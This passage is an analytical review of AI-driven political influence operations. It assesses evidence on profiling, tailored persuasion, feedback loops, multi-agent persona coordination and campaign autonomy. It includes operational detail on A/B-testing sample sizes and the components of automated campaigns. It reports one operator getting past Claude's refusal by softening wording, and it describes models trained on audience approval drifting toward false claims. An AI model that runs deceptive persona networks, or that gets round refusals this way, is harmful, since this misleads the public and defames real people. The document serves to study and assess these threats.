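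Even a published override rate could mislead. Suppose a network makes 5,000 decisions in a day, and the operator checks 50 and changes 5. The operator has overridden 0.1 per cent of all decisions but 10 per cent of those checked. If those 50 were typical, the operator would have changed another 495 after checking the rest. A rate of zero could mean either that the model did what the operator wanted or that nobody checked.

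To tell these situations apart, an investigator would need to know how many decisions the model made, how many a person reviewed and how many that person changed. A model developer may be able to count only the decisions the model made, because an operator can edit or discard a reply after it leaves the developer's servers. The developer will not see the change unless the operator feeds it back to the model.

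## Profiling targets and tailoring messages

When the model had Marta answer the teacher, all it knew about the teacher was one post. An operator could also have given it her age, her politics and a year of her old comments. People often call this work "profiling" or "microtargeting", but those words cover three different activities:

- Sorting places people in groups. A program might list the teacher with the town's other public employees and treat them all alike.
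- Building a file, or dossier, means collecting facts about one person, such as where the teacher works and whom she argues with.
- Tailoring to an individual means writing a message for that person and nobody else.

An operator can do any of these without the others. Marta's reply suited the teacher, although there was no file on the teacher. A police force can keep a file on someone for decades and never write to them. So a leaked database shows that somebody collected data, but not that anyone on the list received a personal message.

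Operators can also adapt a message to a whole group, which takes very little data. *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes an article on a Chinese content farm that still contained a line from an AI prompt, with instructions to write a version for Taiwanese readers in Traditional Chinese, no longer than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but a research team found it in the editing history. The French advertising agency that worked for any political side had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. Anthropic reports that the agency's websites published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages, and that most of the articles it identified drew little visible response.

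### GoLaxy

The best-known claim that a company tailors propaganda to individuals concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing firm founded in 2010 by a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages in Mandarin that appeared to be the firm's internal documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he used a language model to translate them. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released the pages that September as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

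GoLaxy's system for spreading propaganda is called "GoPro", according to Defense One (2025). The Japan News' *Taiwan Alarmed by China’s AI-Driven Election Interference* (2026) summarises the process laid out in the documents:

1. The company monitors the internet and picks out people who influence public opinion.
2. It analyses each target's psychological tendencies, values and language, including regional dialect.
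3. It uses AI to generate a persona likely to appeal to that target.
4. Through a fake account, the persona sends the target information and holds natural-seeming conversations.

The first step is a form of sorting, the second builds a file, and the last two tailor the approach to one person. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Goldstein said of such tailoring, "That hasn't been done before." But the Internet Research Agency's employees did adapt what they said to individual Americans, so only doing it for thousands of people at once would be new.

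Goldstein and Benson described GoLaxy's work in an essay for *The New York Times*, reprinted in *The Salt Lake Tribune* as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They write that GoLaxy helped reduce opposition in Hong Kong to the 2020 national security law. The company searched 180,000 Twitter accounts for participants and opinion leaders, then used fake profiles to "correct" what it regarded as lies. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it suggested ways to undermine the governing Democratic Progressive Party and recommended using bot networks to widen political divisions. It had profiles of more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts.

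Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, also studied the documents. The Tribune's *Chinas data warfare exposed in Taiwan election meddling* reports that GoLaxy's Taiwanese database sorted politicians by their stance towards China and included 23 million household records from restricted sources, roughly one for every person in Taiwan.

The American files are harder to assess. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security says that GoLaxy profiled 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The Record says that the list included at least 117 Republican members. *Beijing's Bot Army Has Names, Addresses, and a Customer List*, a justicemoms newsletter summarising Doublethink Lab's analysis, says instead that the system targeted every member of the 117th Congress, which had 535 voting members. The repeated 117 suggests that someone misread the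 number. It is also unclear what a "profile" contained. Goldstein said on the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) that the documents included many headshots of Americans, but that he could not tell what GoLaxy was collecting about them.

GoLaxy said it focused on business intelligence. It denied having developed a bot network or tools for profiling individuals psychologically, or having supported activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. It also said it had not collected data targeting American officials and was not under the authority of any government body.

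#### Sales material and evidence of use

Benson concluded that a disgruntled employee had leaked a mixed collection of documents, including presentations that may have been meant to sell the system to clients. These documents are the only source for the claim that the Hong Kong operation worked. In Taiwan, the party that GoLaxy wanted to weaken won the presidency, though Benson points out that nobody knows how it would have done without the interference.

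The tailored conversations are the least certain part. Goldstein and Benson write in their essay that GoLaxy has "already deployed its technology", but they also say that the documents contained no examples of the conversations. Vanderbilt's news office wrote more cautiously that the firm had "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns.

The system's age is another reason for caution. Goldstein told the podcast that the diagrams mostly show older kinds of neural network, and that he and Benson inferred a move to generative AI from partnerships advertised on GoLaxy's website. One was with DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out in January 2025. GoLaxy could not have used R1 for the Taiwanese election a year earlier or in Hong Kong in 2020.

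There is better evidence that the company collected data and created accounts. According to The Tribune, a weekly monitoring report before Taiwan's election covered more than 600,000 online interactions, which looks like routine work rather than a sales promise. The justicemoms newsletter says that Doublethink Lab checked ten personas listed in the documents and found that their email accounts were real. Most had working phone numbers, and eight were linked to accounts on Medium and Pinterest. Four other accounts named in the documents were still on Facebook and X, one of them active. If the newsletter's summary is right, someone did set up accounts for these personas, but that doesn't show that a model ever studied a person's fears and tailored messages to them.

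When *The New York Times* asked GoLaxy for comment, pages began to disappear from the company's website, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions suggest that the company did not want attention on those relationships, but they don't show how it used the system.

### The platform aimed at Malaysia

The thousand fake accounts for Malaysian politics belonged to a platform sold by the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. Anthropic labels the case GTG-84005. Investigators had more evidence in this case than a marketing brochure, because the operator built the system with Claude.

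The operator used Claude to build a targeting system for all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. It concentrated on disputes over race, religion and royalty. Although the records covered individual voters, the targeting Anthropic describes worked by constituency, so it sorted voters into large groups.

It is unclear what this data contributed to the rest of the operation. A thousand accounts spread over 222 constituencies is four or five each, and their main purpose was to inflate engagement figures. One request was for a million artificial views in support of the sitting prime minister, which requires no knowledge of any voter. The platform also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which mostly published real reporting that a model had rewritten. Anthropic does not describe any posts that varied by constituency, or any voter who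 received a message because of something in the records.

The view counts on the platform's dashboards are unverified, and they would be poor evidence of an audience even if they were accurate, because the platform was designed to produce artificial views. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

An experiment on tailoring has to compare messages from a model that has personal data with messages from the same model without it. If it instead compares the tailored messages with no message, or with one written by a human, the result mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the model's arguments.

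*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

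The researchers tried three methods of personalisation. In the simplest, they added the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained the model on earlier conversations, along with these answers and nine demographic and political details about each person. In the third, a separate scoring model used the same kinds of data to choose the most promising of several possible replies.

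Across all methods and studies, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
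| Having a scoring model choose each reply, with open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The scoring model helped commercial models much less, by 0.63 points on average, which is close to the gain from personal data. The researchers also found that each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. By that measure, using a participant's personal data added about as much as making one or two more claims, whether or not they were true.

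Adapting to the listener may still help. Even the models without personal data could read what the participant wrote and respond to it, so the experiment measured what personal data adds when participants are already explaining their views. Such data might help more with a single post that gets no reply, where the writer has no other information about the reader. The participants had supplied the data themselves, so it was probably more accurate than what an operator could infer from old posts, but the researchers did not have the kind of private or emotional material that GoLaxy claimed to use.

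#### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested tailored messages on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

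The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the researchers randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to a hundred of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, a model trained on past successful comments imitated the forum's style. The software drafted sixteen replies to each post, a model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

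Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0 per cent of the time, generic replies 16.8 per cent, and replies in the forum's own style 9 per cent. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If these were evenly divided, each condition had about 160 posts, and the gap between personalised and generic replies was about two deltas. Their confidence intervals, 13 to 25 per cent and 12 to 23 per cent, overlap almost completely. The experiment provides no good evidence that personalisation helps, though it was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

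All three conditions did much better than human commenters, whose rate was about 3 per cent, but the researchers did not assign people at random to write the human comments. Some of the AI accounts also invented relevant experience, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A false claim to have lived through something may persuade readers even when the model knows nothing about them, and the published percentages don't separate this effect from the effect of tailoring.

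The main ethical objection was that the team deceived people without their consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In the personalised condition, the researchers also inferred users' ethnicity and politics. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the forum's moderators complained that the team added personalisation without a further ethics review. The team admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports.

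The team wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running and then abandoned the study. The percentages are therefore interim results that have not had the scrutiny of a full published paper.

#### Later studies, and an earlier figure that causes confusion

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues as showing a much larger effect, with personalisation raising the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent over a persuader without personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment as a contest in which GPT-4, given demographic information, beat human debaters. If the figure comes from that comparison, it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. The figure is also easy to misread because it refers to odds, not the success rate.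 If a persuader succeeds 30 per cent of the time, raising the odds by 81.2 per cent raises the success rate to about 44 per cent.

*Successive Training Stages* can't isolate the effect of personalisation, because it personalised messages in the same way for every model it compared and only the control group read texts that weren't personalised.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested charity appeals, points to a risk for operators who tailor messages. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in the second of its two studies but not in the first, and messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If, for example, a correct profile raised the average donation by ten cents and a wrong one lowered it by twenty, personalised messages would raise more than generic ones only when more than two thirds of the profiles were right.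 An operator who guesses people's age and politics from their posts may not be that accurate, and is unlikely to find out whether they are.

According to the study, the result was better because the human writers in the second study wrote for their own demographic group, while those in the first had to write for several groups. This suggests that knowing a community from the inside helped more than having a list of its members' attributes.

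Tailoring may be better at getting a response than at changing an opinion. Goldstein told the podcast about a test in which a model used people's LinkedIn pages to write them individual emails about presenting a paper at a distant event, followed by an AI-generated phone call. Between 70 and 80 per cent clicked through. He gave no figure for a standard email with the same follow-up, so it is unclear how much tailoring contributed. A click or an answer could still be useful to an influence operation because it starts a conversation.

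### Choosing whom to approach, and whom to attack

A file on a person can help an operator choose targets even if it doesn't improve the wording of a message. According to the justicemoms newsletter, GoLaxy narrowed the 180,000 Hong Kong accounts to about 3,000 key figures and 100 influencers. That lets an operator ignore more than 98 per cent of the accounts and concentrate on people others listen to. Even a small operation could follow a hundred people closely. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked whether GoLaxy picked the right hundred.

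Choosing targets is the best-documented use of profiling. The GoLaxy papers and the Malaysian platform show people building tools to do this, and the Iranian opposition network sorted its targets by age, occupation and arrest history. None of these cases shows that better selection changed an outcome.

Files can also help an operator harm the people in them. GoLaxy reportedly matched 5,000 Taiwanese accounts to real people, which it called "virtual-real mapping". Someone would need a person's legal name to threaten or arrest them, but not to argue with them online through a persona. Goldstein and Benson's essay doesn't describe anyone using the files to make threats or arrests.

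Anthropic found a more direct attempt in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator ran a recurring operation to track opposition politicians. The operator also asked Claude to produce material naming real people as militants, so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, the operator used Claude to prepare dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude researched the allegations and found nothing to support them. It refused some of the work after recognising one document as political defamation, but the operator softened the wording and carried on.

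The intended readers of these documents were officials or the public, so psychological profiles of the people named in them would have added little. The operator needed a name and an accusation that others might believe. In these cases, operators tried to use files to smear and intimidate people, but Anthropic does not report that anyone was arrested or silenced as a result.

In the Central African case, the operator decided which people to accuse, and Claude's only independent decision was to refuse. In the Hong Kong case, a program may have ranked the accounts, but the published descriptions don't establish whether a person approved the final list of 3,000.

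## Adapting to feedback and coordinating without instructions

An operator can choose targets before a campaign starts, and people's reactions to the posts can then change what the network does next. A closed-loop system posts something, measures the response and uses the result to change the next post, unlike a timer that repeats a slogan every hour.

Influence operations used closed loops before language models existed. The Internet Research Agency's staff counted likes and retweets, and its reviewers told writers what to change. A model can take over the whole cycle if a program gives it the engagement figures. In the bridge-toll example, Marta's record would become part of a closed loop if the program also stored that her joke about the roof drew six replies and her complaint about the toll drew none, and the model then wrote more jokes for her.

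### How many readers a test needs

If one post gets six replies and another gets none, the difference may be luck. Advertisers and news sites run A/B tests to find out which of two messages works better. A program splits readers at random into two groups, shows each group a different version and compares the share who respond. The random split makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the version they saw.

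Suppose 2.0 per cent of readers respond to version A of a post, which complains about the price of the toll, and 2.6 per cent respond to version B, which complains about queues at the toll booths. The operator has to estimate these rates from the responses. If 500 people see each version, A will get about 10 responses and B about 13. But chance typically shifts the gap by about five responses in either direction, so A would come out ahead roughly a quarter of the time. If 10,000 people see each version, the expected counts are 200 and 260. Chance typically shifts that gap by only about 21, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 60.

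Statisticians usually fix two standards before a test. A significance level of 5 per cent means that if the versions are really equal, the test will wrongly declare a difference one time in twenty. A power of 80 per cent means that if the gap is real and as large as expected, the test will detect it four times in five. For the toll posts, the number of exposures that each version needs is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.026 × 0.974) ÷ (0.026 − 0.020)² ≈ 9,800

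The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two standards. The middle bracket measures how much responses vary from reader to reader, and the last term is the square of the gap. So the test takes about 10,000 exposures per version, or 20,000 altogether. Because the gap is squared, a smaller one takes many more exposures to detect. Telling 2.0 per cent from 2.3 per cent takes about 37,000 per version.

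Real response rates can be lower still. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used an archive of randomised headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. The median click rate was 1.0 per cent, but some gaps between headlines were wide. For one article, a headline about a superhero with a mental illness got 1.20 per cent and another got 0.27 per cent. A test could detect a difference that large with about 1,300 exposures per version.

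If each post reaches fifty people, a persona network would have to publish both versions of the toll post two hundred times to get 10,000 exposures for each. Identical copies would make the accounts easy to find, as they did with scripted bots. The model could reword every copy, but the test would then compare two themes instead of two texts. The network also can't split readers at random, because the platform's ranking software determines who sees an ordinary post. If Marta gets more responses than Pavel, her followers may just be more talkative than his.

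An operator without an audience could ask a model to guess which version of a message people will prefer. Jung and An tested this on 2,892 pairs of headlines whose click rates clearly differed. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, picked the winner 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than chance. It favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1 per cent of the time. After Jung and An trained the small model on the clicks from thousands of earlier tests, its score rose to 86.5 per cent. Training on real responses improved accuracy more than using a stronger model did, but somebody first had to collect those responses. It is unclear whether a skill learned from one site's headlines would carry over to arguments between neighbours.

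A model can respond to feedback in words without any statistics. If the teacher answers that the toll costs less than a bus ticket, the model can have Marta reply to that point at once. This adapts the argument to one person, but it doesn't show whether the same reply would work on anyone else.

### When approval changes the message

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used feedback from a simulated audience to train two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained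 it to predict the audience's comments.

They then gave each trained model 1,024 new items per task and set its messages against those of the same model before training. A model that had learned nothing would win half of these contests. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained self | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
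|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The largest gain in engagement came with the largest rise in false claims. The number of Qwen's social media posts flagged for false claims rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. The abstract's figure of a 188.6 per cent increase is correct, though 95 per cent of the posts still passed the check. Some errors were small. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, but the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

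The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation. Llama's own increase was 26.2 per cent, so the mix-up doesn't exaggerate the trade-off.

Training on audience approval did not always make the models less truthful. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographic profiles, such as age and income, instead of biographies. The models still won more votes, but false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average. Populist rhetoric, such as attacks on a "radical progressive left", increased with both audiences. What a model learns from approval therefore depends on the audience and on how the model wrote before training.

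El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. They did not check the campaign statements or social media posts this way. They acknowledge that real users, who can draw on knowledge from outside the simulation, might punish fabrications.

The experiment matters for control because training that rewarded approval made the models drift even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. Suppose the operator in the toll example orders accurate complaints about the price. If exaggerated prices draw more replies, and the loop keeps whatever draws replies, Marta's posts will become less accurate without anyone deciding that they should. Many operators wouldn't mind false claims, but drift can hurt them too. If attacks on the mayor draw more replies than complaints about the toll, Marta's posts might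 turn against the mayor, even if the mayor is the client's ally.

Such drift reduces the operator's control over the message, but it gives the model operational control only if nobody else can notice the change in time to correct it. A person reading fifty of Qwen's later posts would find two or three flagged ones on average, and would have to check the source article to learn that 80 should have been 78.

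El and Zou changed the models' parameters, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can refuse to allow it. OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, though they report no comparable block on training for sales or engagement. An operator who can't retrain a model can still put response figures into its memory files, but El and Zou did not test whether that leads to the same drift.

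### Coordination without central command

The accounts in a persona network also have to support one another. In the cases described so far, their instructions usually came from a manager, a spreadsheet or a shared file. In coordination without central command, each agent chooses its own actions based on a shared goal and what it sees the others doing.

Orlando and colleagues looked for this kind of coordination in a simulated network modelled on X. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Forty more agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of these agents shared the campaign's outlook and half opposed it. All fifty ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

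Each simulation lasted 50 steps, and Orlando and colleagues ran three simulations under each of three regimes:

- With a common goal, the campaign agents knew what to promote but not who else was promoting it.
- With known teammates, they also had the names of the other nine.
- With joint planning, they knew their teammates and held a private discussion every five steps. Each agent saw figures on the group's recent posts and proposed three tactics, and an orchestrator merged the proposals into a ranked list of five for everyone to follow.

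| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of their comments that went to one another | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Density (share of possible ties among them that existed) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clustering (how often an agent's contacts were also in contact) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
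| Reciprocity (how far ties ran both ways) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity in meaning between their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positive tone of their comments to one another | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts containing the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

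Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who their teammates are can coordinate them almost as well as joint planning. The two approaches were nearly level on ties inside the group, but naming teammates was less effective on the measures that matter most for spreading a message. It raised the overlap in re-shared posts by 0.03, against 0.07 for joint planning, and produced about 60 per cent of joint planning's gain in re-shares by ordinary agents.

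The small group also made the two regimes look more alike. Ten agents can form only ninety one-way ties, and agents with known teammates already formed about eighty, so joint planning could add only about ten more. Orlando and colleagues list this ceiling as a limitation, along with the small number of runs and the use of a single model.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about how spontaneous the coordination was. The main text says that no regime gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says that the prompt for the second regime added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the basic one. If so, those agents did not simply infer from a list of names that they should coordinate. According to the appendix, a random number generator also helped determine which actions the agents took. The model may therefore have mostly chosen which posts to support and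 what to write, with less control over when to act.

The common-goal regime avoids the problem with the instructions. Its agents never learned who their allies were, but still gave them 82 per cent of their re-shares. Only nine of the other forty-nine agents were allies, so re-sharing at random would have given them about 18 per cent. The hashtag may have helped, because at first only the allies were using it. A shared goal and hashtag seem to have been enough to produce most of the mutual support.

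In the second regime, agents often explained a re-share by saying that several teammates had already engaged with the post. Orlando and colleagues compare this to social learning, in which individuals copy what has worked for others. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its action, but copying would explain how the agents converged without a plan.

With better coordination, ordinary agents re-shared more of the campaign's posts but commented no more often, at about one comment for every three posts under all regimes. The campaign's audience also became no more varied. Agents who already shared its outlook took up the hashtag quickly, more than 80 per cent of them within ten exposures, while opponents took longer. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it, and they did not measure whether any agent's views changed.

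### IO Factory

In IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues published in August 2026, a manager guides the campaign, but the agents under it still make choices. Some agents simulate the civilians who make up the audience, and others, called "operators", run the campaign's public accounts. The manager, which has no account, reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance. Each operator then chooses an action from those that the current phase of the campaign allows, and the software checks the choice before carrying it out.

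The manager also reviews progress in the adaptation phase, and it can revise the guidance or send the campaign back to an earlier phase. Its summaries include how far the simulated civilians' beliefs have moved, which gives it an advantage over real operators, who see likes and replies and have to guess at the beliefs behind them.

In IO Factory, one simulated campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and it moved the two beliefs by almost the same amount. Yet 2.9 per cent of civilians' own posts mentioned the Russian topic, against 1.0 per cent for insects. An operator who could only count posts would have thought the Russian half was going far better.

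Olejnik and colleagues measure such movement as "directional lift", which is how much further civilians' average belief moves towards the campaign's target than in a matched run without operators or a manager. If trust in a source rises from 5.00 to 5.18 on a 0-to-10 scale during a campaign, and from 5.00 to 5.05 in the matched run, the lift is 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13.

In the main experiments, 1,000 operators targeted 10,000 civilians, and Olejnik and colleagues ran thirteen matched pairs for each campaign. The lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.132 for support for eating insects. It was 0.336 in a separate campaign to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to show that the software could handle that many.

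They warn that none of these figures estimates real-world persuasion. When a civilian sees a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which side it supports, how persuasive it is and how confident the judgement is. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the civilian's trust in the source, how often the civilian has already seen the post, and other weights, and the program adds the result to the civilian's belief score. Nobody has checked the formula against real people. In the reported runs, Gemma 4 31B both wrote the campaign's posts and judged them.

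The lift also can't show whether adapting to feedback helped, because every campaign run had both a manager and operators, while the comparison runs had neither. To isolate the manager's contribution, the researchers would have to run the same operators without a manager or with one that could not revise its guidance.

### The prediction that swarms will optimise themselves

In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues published the final version of their paper on AI swarms in *Science*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

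They predict that such swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing". The agents would collect engagement figures, signals from the platform's recommendation software and comments in plain language. With enough of this feedback, a swarm might run millions of small A/B tests and spread the winning versions faster than people could. In the earlier preprint, Schroeder and colleagues expected people to steer the swarm at first while its agents made limited adjustments, with the balance probably shifting towards self-optimisation later. They added that even these systems can't improve without measurable feedback.

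The simulations give the most support to the claim about coordination. Orlando and colleagues' agents backed one another without an orchestrator, and planning together increased their coordination in some respects. But their posts did not vary as the definition requires. The similarity between posts was about 0.90, compared with 0.62 for ordinary agents, and platforms could look for similarity that high. Each simulation used only one platform, so neither tested whether a swarm could spread across several.

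There is less evidence for self-optimisation. El and Zou showed that a small model can learn from a simulated audience's approval, but their models wrote isolated messages and did not manage personas. Agents in Orlando and colleagues' joint-planning regime saw figures on their recent performance and got more re-shares, but they also received a shared list of tactics, so either the figures or the list could explain the improvement. IO Factory contains a complete feedback loop, but nobody has measured what the loop contributes. None of these experiments used real people's reactions to steer a campaign.

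Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, warn that fluent, human-like output from simulated users is not in itself evidence for a theory. They suggest changing one condition at a time and checking whether behaviour shifts as the theory predicts. By that standard, the difference between Orlando and colleagues' regimes is better evidence than the agents' plausible explanations of their behaviour.

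The simulations provide little evidence of how long a swarm could operate without people. Researchers chose the goals, personas and rules in advance, and the agents then worked unattended, but no platform was trying to remove their accounts. Olejnik and colleagues list platform moderation among the features they still want to add.

The supply of readers also limits how fast a swarm could improve. It could write new versions of a post in seconds, but it would have to wait for people to read them. A million tests like the one on the toll posts would take 20 billion exposures, more than two for every person on Earth. A swarm could reduce that number by abandoning weak versions early, testing several features in one post, or looking only for large differences.

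## How autonomous the known campaigns were

The self-improving swarm is still a prediction, but operators have already run real campaigns with few people involved. Officials and reporters call some of these campaigns "autonomous", a word that is ambiguous in the same way as "automated". It can mean that nobody had to be present or that the model made the decisions.

### Two scales

Automation and discretion are easier to judge on separate scales. The test for automation is how long a campaign would continue if everyone involved went home. In the bridge-toll example:

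- If a clerk pastes in each of Marta's replies, the campaign stops at once.
- If a person starts each batch of posts and software publishes them, it stops when the batch runs out.
- If the software starts its own batches, it continues until something breaks or a platform closes the accounts.

The test for discretion is what the model settles:

- It may choose only the wording, after the operator has ordered a complaint about the price.
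- It may choose the action, such as whether Marta answers the teacher or stays silent.
- It may choose the subject and the targets, for example by dropping the price and going after commuters who hate queues.
- It may choose the aim, which here means deciding whether to oppose the toll at all.

None of the operators described so far let a model choose the aim. The same operation can rate differently on the scales for different tasks. For example, the agent Viktor improvised in live chats, but a committee approved at least some of the network's work.

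### Olejnik's three modes

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London uses a scale with three levels of automation in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*. In manual use, people direct all the writing and the model assists them. A semi-automated system writes within fixed limits while people oversee the strategy and review the output. A fully automated system writes, adapts and responds in a continuous loop, often using feedback to improve the results.

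Each step up this scale changes several things at once, but real operations don't always change them together. For example, a program that writes within fixed limits, with nobody reviewing its output, fits none of the three modes.

Olejnik also forecasts three stages, which are different from the modes despite their similar names. He thought that campaigns in 2025 were at the "operator-in-the-loop" stage, where people approve the content and bots carry out scripts. He expected a semi-autonomous stage next, where agents react to trends and hashtags by themselves while people choose targets and tactics. In the medium term, he expected fully autonomous systems that keep improving their own stories and personas. The commercial network of 2025 was already past the first stage in one respect, because Claude decided whether each account should act.

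His experiment tested whether small models could do the writing. It used 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their study, and eight personas, each with an instruction such as "disagree". Four models, including Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome, wrote as every persona in every discussion. They replied first to the original post and then, in a separate round, to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models wrote 11,520 replies in total and never refused.

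One of the four models, Qwen3, also scored all the replies. Its scores for persona fidelity were typically between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Qwen3 gave its own replies the lowest average, so the scoring doesn't seem to have been biased towards them. The scores varied more by persona than by model. The models were much worse at keeping to the length Olejnik asked for, which was about 300 characters. Depending on the model, only 3 to 25 per cent of the replies to original posts came within a fifth of that.

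The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they replied to counter-arguments. Qwen3 rated 69 to 85 per cent of these replies as extreme, compared with 42 to 64 per cent of their replies to original posts. The personas' instructions were the same in both rounds. An operator who lets a model argue with strangers may therefore get more extreme propaganda than the persona would write unprovoked.

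Olejnik concludes that fully automated operations are now feasible on hardware that an individual can buy. He says such an operation needs five components: a capable model, instructions that define each persona, memory, a way of selecting actions, and connections to the platforms. His experiment tested only the first two, and the results are good evidence that a small model can supply the text for an automated campaign. He argues, without testing it, that putting the other components together takes engineering work but no new ability.

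He also thought that covert operators had good reason to avoid models hosted on a developer's servers. He was partly right. In 2026 Anthropic found people at Russian state media and Iranian propaganda institutions using Claude, but the campaigns exposed that September ran on open-weight models.

### Kenya and Bangladesh

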